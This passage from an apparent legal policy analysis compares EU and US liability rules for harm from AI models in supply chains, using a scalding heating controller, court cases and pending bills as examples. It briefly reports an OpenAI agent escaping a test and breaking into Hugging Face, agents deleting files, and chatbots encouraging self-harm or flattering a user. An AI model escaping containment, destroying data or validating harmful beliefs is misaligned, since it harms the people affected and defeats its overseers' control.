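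A rejected applicant who developed diagnosed depression might try to claim it as a personal injury. The argument is possible because the preamble excludes discrimination only "by itself". But she would have to persuade a court that a biased hiring tool was unsafe as well as unfair, and that it caused her illness.

### Who is liable and who is not

The heating firm is liable as the manufacturer of the controller, including for damage caused by a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The laboratory is also liable if the model was defective and made the controller defective, in which case the tenant can claim against both.

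If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This could matter for an American AI laboratory, which may have to appoint a European representative under the AI Act. If there is no importer or representative, the victim can claim from a fulfilment company, one that provides at least two services such as storing, packing or dispatching the product. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule covers some online marketplaces.

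As a component maker, the laboratory escapes liability if it proves that the controller's defect was attributable to the controller's design or to instructions from the heating firm. A mechanical limit on water temperature would have cost little and prevented the burns whatever the model did. If the heating firm left it out, the laboratory could blame the design. Where such a cheap fix exists, this defence puts the cost of compensation on the company that could have made it. The defence is less convincing for an agent that deletes files in many different products, because no single builder's design explains the pattern.

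The landlord only uses the controller, so he is normally not liable under the Directive. The tenant can still sue him under national law, but if her claim is based on fault, she would usually have to prove carelessness, for instance that he had ignored complaints about the hot water. She may also have a claim under her tenancy agreement. The heating firm must compensate her in full even if the landlord's carelessness contributed to her injury, but her own negligence can reduce the award.

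A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. This test does not depend on computing power, so a consultant who fine-tuned the heating model on a few hundred examples could become liable for the result despite using far less computing power than the one-third criterion for model providers requires.

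The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that it did not affect. This is fairly easy for someone who replaces a boiler's pump, but fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the new task, so a modifier may struggle to identify an unaffected part. Its best evidence would come from testing the original and modified models on the same inputs.

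### Control after the sale

The maker of a conventional boiler normally loses control of it on sale, and can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose later. Software makers often keep control, because under the Directive a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Control also covers components and modifications that others supply or carry out with the manufacturer's consent.

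While a manufacturer has control over a product, it cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on the market if the cause is software, an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The Directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that withholds a necessary one may have to compensate for the resulting harm. It is not liable for a missing update if the owner was offered the update and did not install it.

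The consequences for a laboratory depend on how it supplies the model.

| Event | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The original training made the model unsafe | The laboratory cannot blame a later change | The same |
| The laboratory's own update makes the model unsafe | The laboratory cannot blame a later change | The same for anyone who installs the update |
| The laboratory knows of a danger and releases no correction | Its control continues, so it may be liable | Uncertain |
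| The laboratory releases a correction but the heating firm keeps the old version | Liability may continue if the laboratory still runs the old version | The laboratory has a defence for the missing update, but not for a defect present at release |

A laboratory that hosts a model can change it at any time, so it retains control for as long as it runs the model. By building the model into its controller, the heating firm also accepts liability for defects in the model, including any that the laboratory introduces in a later update. The firm therefore has good reason to ask for advance notice of changes and to repeat its temperature tests after each one.

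Downloaded weights fit the definition less well. The laboratory cannot recall or replace the copies, but it can publish a correction, which arguably means it has "the ability to supply" an update. On that reading, the laboratory would have to offer a correction and the heating firm would have to install it, which would match what each company can do. A court might instead decide that the laboratory's control ended when the weights were downloaded, which would give the laboratory less legal reason to correct dangers that emerge later.

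This uncertainty matters less for the many failures that originate in training. If the model had a dangerous tendency when it was released, the laboratory cannot claim that the defect arose afterwards, even if it has had no control since. The dispute over control matters more for new methods of attack and for behaviour that changes after release. A laboratory that qualifies for the open-source exemption is not liable in either case.

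Control also affects the "development risk" defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. For example, researchers might publish a test in 2028 that reveals a flaw in a model released in 2027. A laboratory still hosting that model in 2029 can hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, whereas one whose control ended in 2027 could rely on what experts knew that year.

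The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. This weighs against allowing the defence every time a model behaves unexpectedly, since developers know that this can happen. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

When a laboratory lets customers fine-tune its model through an API, it authorises their modifications, so these may remain within its control as the law defines it. The rule that makes an outside modifier liable might then not apply, although the modifier could still be liable as the manufacturer of its own finished product. For downloaded weights, a licence that expressly permits modification might also count as consent. The preamble supports the opposite view by analogy, because it states that merely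 making it technically possible to connect another company's component is not consent. If courts treat fine-tuning services as within the laboratory's control, laboratories will have a strong reason to check how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards.

### Who bears the loss in the end

Companies liable under the Directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the tenant can collect the whole €100,000 from either the heating firm or the laboratory. Neither company can limit its liability to her by contract, and national law cannot cap the amount. If no liable party can pay, a state may use a compensation scheme, but it does not have to create one.

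The Directive harmonises the victim's rights much more than the division of the loss between liable companies. It lets a company that has compensated the victim claim against the others, but leaves each company's share to national law. One country's court might hold the laboratory 70% responsible, while another's might divide the loss equally or give more weight to the missing temperature limit.

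A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree by contract to give up its recourse against that supplier. To qualify, the supplier must have had fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million when it placed the software on the market. These figures include linked and partner companies, so a start-up that a large laboratory controls would probably not qualify. A supplier that grows later keeps its protection for software it has already sold. The victim can still sue the supplier even if the manufacturer has given up its recourse.

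This rule helps small companies sell components without risking bankruptcy over one accident. It also gives them less reason to make those components safe, although a manufacturer that waives recourse has more reason to test them. The Directive does not guarantee that a waiver in favour of a large laboratory is valid, but it does not expressly forbid one either. Its ban on excluding liability protects only the injured person. National contract law will probably decide whether a laboratory can refuse to reimburse the heating firm.

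### Whether the laboratory has reason to correct the model

Ignorance is a poor defence under the Directive, because liability does not depend on what the laboratory knew, and the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. A laboratory therefore gains much less by never testing its model for dangerous instructions than a Colorado developer gains by not learning about a bias. Testing still carries some risk, because a claimant may obtain the results through disclosure and use them to prove a defect, but the company can avoid the claim by using the results to prevent the injury.

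The earlier retraining example, with its 40% threshold, illustrates the financial incentive. The correction costs €200,000 and avoids €500,000 of harm. The next table is for the case where the harm consists entirely of injuries the Directive covers and the laboratory's fees stay the same.

| Situation | Laboratory's final share | Victims who succeed | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, proof is difficult | 50% | 20% | €50,000 |
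| Equal split, presumptions help victims | 50% | 60% | €150,000 |
| Courts blame the model more than the product | 70% | 60% | €210,000 |
| The laboratory's customers are all insolvent | 100% | 60% | €300,000 |
| Victims sue only the customers, who have waived recourse | 0% | 60% | €0 |

In the second row, easier proof triples the laboratory's incentive to retrain the model, but retraining is still not worthwhile unless the laboratory also bears a larger share of the loss. That share depends on national recourse rules and on contracts. Joint liability costs a laboratory most when its customers are poorly funded, so it has some reason to check which of them use its model for dangerous work.

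The Directive creates no such incentive for harms it does not cover. A laboratory whose model undervalues long careers owes rejected applicants nothing under the Directive, however strong their evidence. The applicants must rely on discrimination law, which in the EU shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer once they present facts suggesting discrimination. This gives the employer a reason to complain to the software firm, but the laboratory comes under pressure only if customers further up the supply chain demand a correction. Businesses that lose money or professional data are also outside the Directive's protection and must rely on contracts or national law.

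### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output or failure led to the damage. Because national fault law can cover financial loss and discrimination, the proposal could have helped victims of some harms that the product liability directive omits.

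According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The dispute resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, argued against more regulation while European developers trail American and Chinese competitors.

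Síkela's first point explains why the Commission gave up, but it does not rebut the case for the law. His second point is right about physical injuries but much less persuasive about other harms. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, told Soares's publication that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove when AI systems make autonomous decisions. Kokalari's concern about costs deserves more weight. Another set of presumptions would add legal expenses for small software firms, including careful ones, and national courts may already be able to ease the burden of proof.

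Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, as the maker of an exploding phone charger must. The product liability directive would already cover an AI system that burned down a house, so her comparison supports the directive more than it supports a new law. Rejected applicants and people who lose savings are stronger examples for supporters of new rules, because the directive does not cover their losses.

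Reviving the old proposal unchanged would help the applicant only partly, because she would still have to show that a company had breached a duty. This would be easiest against the software firm, which will have specific duties on bias under the AI Act, and harder against the laboratory, which has few. To give the laboratory a direct reason to retrain its model, a new law would also have to define what a model developer must do about flaws its customers report.

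Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development, and the summer's hacking incidents have strengthened that demand. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that members of Parliament worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the product liability directive for the break-in by an OpenAI agent, because only natural persons can claim. Even an individual whose private files were destroyed in such an incident might not be compensated, since a company can defend itself by proving that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.

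## American product liability: models as products and as components

Each American state has its own product liability rules, most of them made by judges, and the country has no equivalent of the EU's product liability directive. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. If it does, a developer could owe compensation to someone hurt by another company's product, either because the developer's model was defective or because the developer helped build the model into that product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a claim of this kind against Google go forward, but the parties agreed to settle before any trial.

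Suppose the heating controller from the European example scalds a tenant in an American city.

### What the tenant has to prove

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how American law moved away from strict liability for most product claims. In 1965 the Restatement of Torts, a summary of state law that judges often follow, adopted the rule that a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a dangerously defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Most cases then involved manufacturing defects, in which one item differs from its intended design, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. This category seldom fits AI, because every copy of a model has the same weights.

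The tenant would more likely claim a design defect, meaning that the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Most courts decide this by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The third Restatement, published in 1998, is more demanding because it requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product's useful features. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this test, but a practical alternative is strong evidence under either one.

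She could also claim that the companies failed to warn of a danger users would not notice. In many states a component supplier can meet this duty by warning the business that buys the component, so the laboratory might only have to tell the heating firm that the model sometimes returns dangerous temperatures.

The tenant could also bring a negligence claim, whether or not the model is a product. She would have to show that the laboratory owed her a duty of care and did not take enough care. Negligence and design claims both involve weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm, but negligence concerns what the company did rather than the product itself. Under the European directive, she would not have to prove carelessness or a better design.

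### Product, service or speech

American courts confined strict liability to products largely because they did not want to impose it on doctors, accountants and other professionals. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, an article published by a University of Minnesota law journal in March 2026, considers it unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

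Sharkey would replace the distinction with a test of scale, under which a product claim can proceed if the defendant exposed society to grave and widespread harm. A model with millions of users would easily qualify. But the test needs some further limit, because a newspaper or a broadcaster might also qualify, and courts have long refused to apply strict liability to words and ideas.

The fullest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app and its model, along with the company's two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations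 are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia could therefore pursue her claims that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

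Age checks and content settings are design choices made by the system builder. The distinction between design choices and ideas is much harder to apply to a laboratory whose training has left a model inclined to encourage self-harm, because the failure consists entirely of words. The laboratory would argue that the complaint is about ideas, and the plaintiff would argue that training is a design choice. The problem does not arise with the heating controller, because a water temperature is not an idea.

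The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. The ruling left the question open, and it has come up again in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

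Plaintiffs can avoid the dispute over whether a model is a product by suing for negligence. In 2023 a California court held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims over them to continue (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms.

### When a component maker is liable

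Section 5 of the third Restatement makes the supplier of a component liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The second rule applies when a component is not itself defective but is unsuitable for the product it is built into. The Restatement's commentary adds that building a component to the buyer's specification, or giving technical advice about it, does not by itself amount to substantial participation.

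In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila uses this body of law to work out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Botero Arcila would have courts consider, among other factors, each company's expertise, how much it contributed to the harm, and whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use. Courts would also consider the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient, which comes close to asking who was the cheapest cost avoider.

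If the laboratory hosts a general-purpose model and the heating firm uses it through an ordinary API account, the tenant has to rely on the first rule. She could argue that a model is defective if it outputs a scalding temperature when given correct readings and clear instructions. The laboratory would compare its model to steel, which is safe for most purposes, and blame the firm for letting a language model control hot water without a mechanical limit. That defense is weaker when the failure, such as an agent's tendency to delete files, recurs in many unrelated products. The second rule hardly applies, because the laboratory gives all its customers the same documents and the same API.

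The rule could apply if the two companies tune the model together. If the laboratory's engineers help choose the training examples, set the temperature range and decide that the controller needs no separate limit, the laboratory could be liable even if its model works well everywhere else. It knows how the model will be used, can foresee burns, and is present when a safeguard would be cheapest to add. An awkward side effect is that a laboratory can reduce its exposure by refusing to help customers with safety, even though its help might have prevented the accident.

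If the weights are public, the laboratory may never learn that the controller exists, so the second rule is again unlikely to apply. The tenant could try to prove that the model was already defective on release, but she would have to show that giving away weights counts as commercial distribution and, if the heating firm fine-tuned its copy, that the defect was in the original model. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan treats open-source release as one of the limits on the scope of product liability in a 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

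Sharkey sees a possible duty for developers to warn about what others later do to their models. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could be liable for failing to warn of asbestos parts that someone else had added. By analogy, Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator may have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on abusive images of children. The precedent is narrower, however, because it is a maritime law decision and covers equipment that needs the dangerous part to work, whereas a model works with its safeguards in place.

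### How the Florida court treated Google

Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app. Garcia's complaint alleged that the app's founders developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, and that they left to build Character.AI on similar technology after Google refused to release LaMDA for safety reasons.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Google would not become a component supplier just because the app used similar technology that Google had made public. But the complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and had supplied cloud services and specialised processors without which the app would not have been a product. The judge thought this alleged involvement supported the theory of substantial participation, and let the component claim proceed.

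The reasoning about processors is the weakest part of the ruling. The judge distinguished an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but still had not substantially participated in integrating them. Renting out computers, even essential ones, seems to involve less participation in a product's design than the seat company had.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. On knowledge, the judge relied on allegations that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its models. On substantial help, the judge contrasted Google's tailored services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, where the platforms had offered terrorists only what they offered everyone. An ordinary API account looks more like Twitter's service than like Google's alleged partnership.

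Google denies all of this. Its spokesperson said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Main claims | Ruling | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices | May 2025: most claims may proceed | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
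| Raine v. OpenAI | Wrongful death, strict product liability, negligence | None on the merits | Part of a coordinated California proceeding |
| Soelberg family's federal suit against OpenAI | Wrongful death | April 2026: the case need not wait for a related state suit | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting suit | Claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman | None known | OpenAI's request for dismissal pending in October 2026 |
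| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | Interference with a settlement, aiding abuse of process, unlicensed legal practice | None on dismissal | Pending in October 2026 |

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle Garcia's case and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement is not a finding that Google was liable. Other judges may find the 2025 order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

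The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists strict product liability among their claims. At the end of January 2026 a judge grouped their case with about a dozen others, including one about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). That August the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

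The murder-suicide has also led to a federal lawsuit, which OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause because of the state case. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he refused because the two suits allege different harms and could end differently. His ruling did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. In its motion in the Florida shooting suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

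The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged legal work for Graciela Dela Torre, whose disability claim Nippon had settled in January 2024. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT later agreed with Dela Torre that her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she then dismissed him and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings against Nippon. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability doctrine.

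The reply is somewhat persuasive against OpenAI, but Nippon has not brought a product liability claim. Its losses are mainly legal costs, which product liability law seldom covers without injury or property damage. The court may decide whether a chatbot's developer can practise law without a licence, but probably not whether a model is a product.

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Iowa brought a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Claims about misleading statements do not depend on how a court classifies the model. But they are better suited to a company that advertises to the public, because a laboratory that only supplies the heating firm has promised the tenant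 nothing.

In almost all these cases the defendant both trained the model and sold the chatbot. Only the claim against Google concerned the liability of a company further up the supply chain.

### Proving that a better model was possible

The easiest alternative design for the tenant to propose is the mechanical limit on water temperature. It helps her claim against the heating firm, but as in Europe, it also lets the laboratory blame the controller. To win on the model's design, she has to show that when the laboratory supplied the model, it could have trained a safer one that was nearly as useful.

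Evidence of a workable alternative may come from a rival's model or from published research. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, described one for the original training of an older Claude model. A lawyer could cite such a result, so a laboratory that expects this has a reason to keep its research private. The laboratory's next model is also useful evidence, but federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a correction made after the accident to prove a defect. She can use it to show that a correction was feasible if the defendant denies that one was. California's courts do not apply this restriction to strict liability claims.

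Another difficulty is that retraining usually reduces failures without eliminating them. Suppose the original model returns a scalding temperature 10 times in a million readings, and a retrained one would do so 4 times. Retraining would have prevented 60% of these accidents, so the tenant can argue that it would probably have prevented hers. If the retrained model would still fail 6 times in a million, retraining would have prevented only 40%. A plaintiff normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, and no tenant could do so on those figures. The laboratory could therefore omit an improvement that would have prevented 40% of the accidents, and not have to compensate any of the victims.

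Records of the accident would allow better proof. An expert could run both models many times on the readings from that night and compare the answers. This is possible only if the heating firm kept the readings and the laboratory can still run the old model.

*When the Tool Breaks*, an article about AI for lawyers, takes a different approach to alternative designs. It opens with a lawyer whom a court punished for relying on invented case holdings from CoCounsel, a research tool sold by Thomson Reuters. Nobody sued or sanctioned the company. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) argue that using a generative model for such research is itself a design defect when a feasible alternative would not fabricate anything. Under this theory, the plaintiff would not have to argue about how the model was trained. The claim would be against the company that chose to use a generative model, and would do nothing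 to make the laboratory train a more accurate one. The vendor could reply that a tool that only retrieves existing cases does not do the same job as one that drafts a brief.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan would hold AI developers liable mainly under negligence law, with two changes. First, courts would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Second, they would borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

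The tenant's case would qualify, since nobody expects a heating system to scald people. She would not need an expert on training methods, but the laboratory could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Negligence also covers harm from models that a company has not sold to anyone. Hugging Face might therefore sue for negligence over the break-in by an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test. A product claim would face the objection that there was no product on the market.

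The proposal's main weakness is that it helps most with spectacular failures. A model that gives some patients slightly worse medical advice does nothing resembling a crime, so those patients would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. Courts also cannot easily judge a laboratory's choice of training tasks, as Shavell's work implies. And a malfunction in the controller does not show whether the laboratory or the heating firm was careless.

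Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a laboratory took enough care. The laboratory would judge its own precautions, as Hirschoff and Calabresi recommended. Courts originally justified strict liability for manufacturing defects on similar grounds. Sharkey lists three: manufacturers are better placed to test their products, they can spread losses through insurance or prices, and it is hard to prove what went wrong in a factory. All three apply at least as well to a company that trains AI models.

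Ramakrishnan's best argument against strict liability is that developers cannot charge for all the benefits their models create. Suppose a model creates $10 million of value, of which the developer earns $2 million, and causes $3 million of harm. A developer liable for all the harm would not release the model, even though society would be $7 million better off with it. This objection is serious for public weights, which earn the developer little, and for misuse by strangers. It is weaker for a paid service, because the owner can raise the price to cover the cost of accidents.

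In a report for Mozilla (2025) on European law, Botero Arcila proposed a compromise much like Ramakrishnan's. Companies along the chain would share liability if they were at fault, victims would face a lighter burden of proof, and stricter rules would apply in some cases.

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether liability increases knowledge of risks. Sharkey thinks that lawsuits reveal information, as they have with medicines, and give manufacturers a reason to keep testing after a sale. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage laboratories from investigating and disclosing dangers that nobody yet understands. The Florida order supports Ramakrishnan here. The claim that Google aided and abetted the harm survived partly because Google's own employees had studied the risks, so a company that had never studied them would have been safer from that claim. In Sharkey's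 example, manufacturers cannot choose to leave risks unstudied, because the Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that AI needs regulation before release as well as liability.

### Proposals on when a deployer answers as a developer

Two proposals would settle the product question by statute. A third measure, already law in California, removes a defence.

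| Measure | Status | When another company answers as the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published in July 2026 as a template for states | Its unforeseeable alteration causes the harm, or it controls a frontier model itself |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The law does not address this |

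Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue. Under the bill, the heating firm could be liable as a developer if it substantially altered the model or knowingly used it for something it was not intended to do. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

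The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is more favourable to deployers. It covers general models capable of causing death or other serious harm if they operated without meaningful human control, and names the developer as the manufacturer. A developer can avoid liability only by proving that someone else altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such an alteration, nor does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer that publishes its model's weights would therefore struggle to argue that the loss of safeguards through fine-tuning was unforeseeable.

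The bill's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, may be broader than its drafters intended. A heating firm that downloads weights and runs an unaltered copy arguably controls a model, which would make the firm a manufacturer along with the laboratory. If the firm used the same model through an API, it would be only a deployer.

All the companies in the chain would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, but only "to the extent" that each one's acts were a proximate cause. A court could read those words as limiting each company's liability to its own share of the harm, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability. Legislators who adopt the template should choose either joint liability or liability by share.

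Under the template bill, developers would gain much less by not looking for defects in their models. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider how well the developer had tested it, including testing whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. The bill also treats harmful outputs as the product of the model, which may settle their status under state law, but a state law cannot remove a First Amendment defence.

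California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that another company was at fault. In the tenant's case, the heating firm and the laboratory could still blame each other, but neither could use the model's autonomy as a defense. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains a similar rule.

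### Whether a laboratory one step removed expects to pay

Victims usually sue the company whose name they know. Garcia's lawyers could link Google to the app through the app's founders, a cloud contract and a $2.7 billion licensing deal, but few API suppliers have such visible ties to a customer. The tenant may learn which model the controller used only after suing the heating firm, which then has a strong incentive to blame the laboratory.

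The earlier retraining example helps show the laboratory's incentive. Retraining costs $200,000 and avoids $500,000 of harm, all of it from physical injuries. The percentages below are illustrative, and fees do not change.

| Situation | Court accepts the type of claim | Victim proves it | Laboratory's share | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product status in dispute, better design required | 60% | 50% | 50% | $75,000 |
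| Product status settled, better design required | 100% | 50% | 50% | $125,000 |
| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine | 100% | 80% | 50% | $200,000 |
| The same, but the builder left out a cheap safeguard | 100% | 80% | 10% | $40,000 |

Both bills would declare models to be products, which would raise the laboratory's incentive to retrain but leave it well below the cost. Making proof easier would raise the incentive enough for retraining to pay for itself. In the last row, the laboratory has little reason to retrain, which may be the right result if a temperature limit would have prevented most of the harm.

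How much the laboratory pays also depends on the state. In Florida, much as in Colorado, each defendant generally pays only for its own fault, so the tenant could not collect a bankrupt heating firm's share from the laboratory. California generally makes negligent defendants jointly liable for medical bills and lost wages, but not for pain and suffering. A laboratory therefore has more reason to worry about poorly funded customers in California than in Florida.

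American juries can also award punitive damages, which let a victim collect more than she lost. In the first row of the table, retraining would be worthwhile for the laboratory if the total award were about 2.7 times the harm. But punitive damages usually require proof that a company knew of a serious danger and disregarded it, so a laboratory that avoided learning of the danger is less likely to pay them.

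## Contracts and insurance that move the cost to someone else

A court may hold an AI developer half responsible for an accident, but a contract can leave its customer to pay the full cost, which the customer may pass to an insurer. The large developers' standard terms leave most losses with their customers, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

### Whether the companies will bargain their way to the right result

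The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient arrangement whatever the law's starting point. If a laboratory can remove a bias for less than the bias costs its customers, they will pay it to do so, even if the law puts the whole loss on them. On this view the law's first allocation hardly matters, because contracts will correct it. The argument has four premises:

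1. Both sides know the risk.
2. They can negotiate.
3. Each can pay what the deal requires.
4. Each can enforce the deal.

Suppose a small employer pays an AI developer $6,000 a year for API access and builds its own tool to rank job applicants. It receives 60 applications a year, half of them from people over 50. The model recommends 50% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones. The employer would need nearly 400 applicants in each age group, or about 13 years of records, to detect that gap reliably from its own results. It could instead test the model on invented pairs of CVs, which would add little in fees but require some expertise. The first premise is therefore doubtful for this employer, though it could hold for a larger one.

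The employer also cannot negotiate, so it can only accept the published terms or try another supplier, whose terms are likely to be similar. State of AI, a website that collects industry figures, cites a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% promised that their product would match its documentation. One customer paying $6,000 has little influence on standard terms, though small customers can still benefit if a laboratory improves its terms for everyone to win business.

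Money is another obstacle. Retraining in the earlier example costs $200,000, 33 times what this employer pays in annual fees, so the employer would have to share the cost with many other customers it does not know. If it accepts the risk instead, it must be able to pay when an applicant wins a claim.

Even if the laboratory broke a promise, the employer might not bring a claim, because few businesses would go through arbitration to recover $6,000. Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* require disputes to go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. Customers also give up the right to join a class action, so they cannot share the expense of a case.

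The applicant also has no part in the bargain, and the two companies will negotiate only over losses that one of them expects to bear. Fees may shift some of that liability, as in Tsoy's model.

A powerful customer may be able to get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026, does not require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. Its liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. Procurement rules limit what federal agencies may sign, so bargaining power may not fully explain these terms. Even this agreement does not commit OpenAI to correcting defects.

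### What the laboratories' standard terms provide

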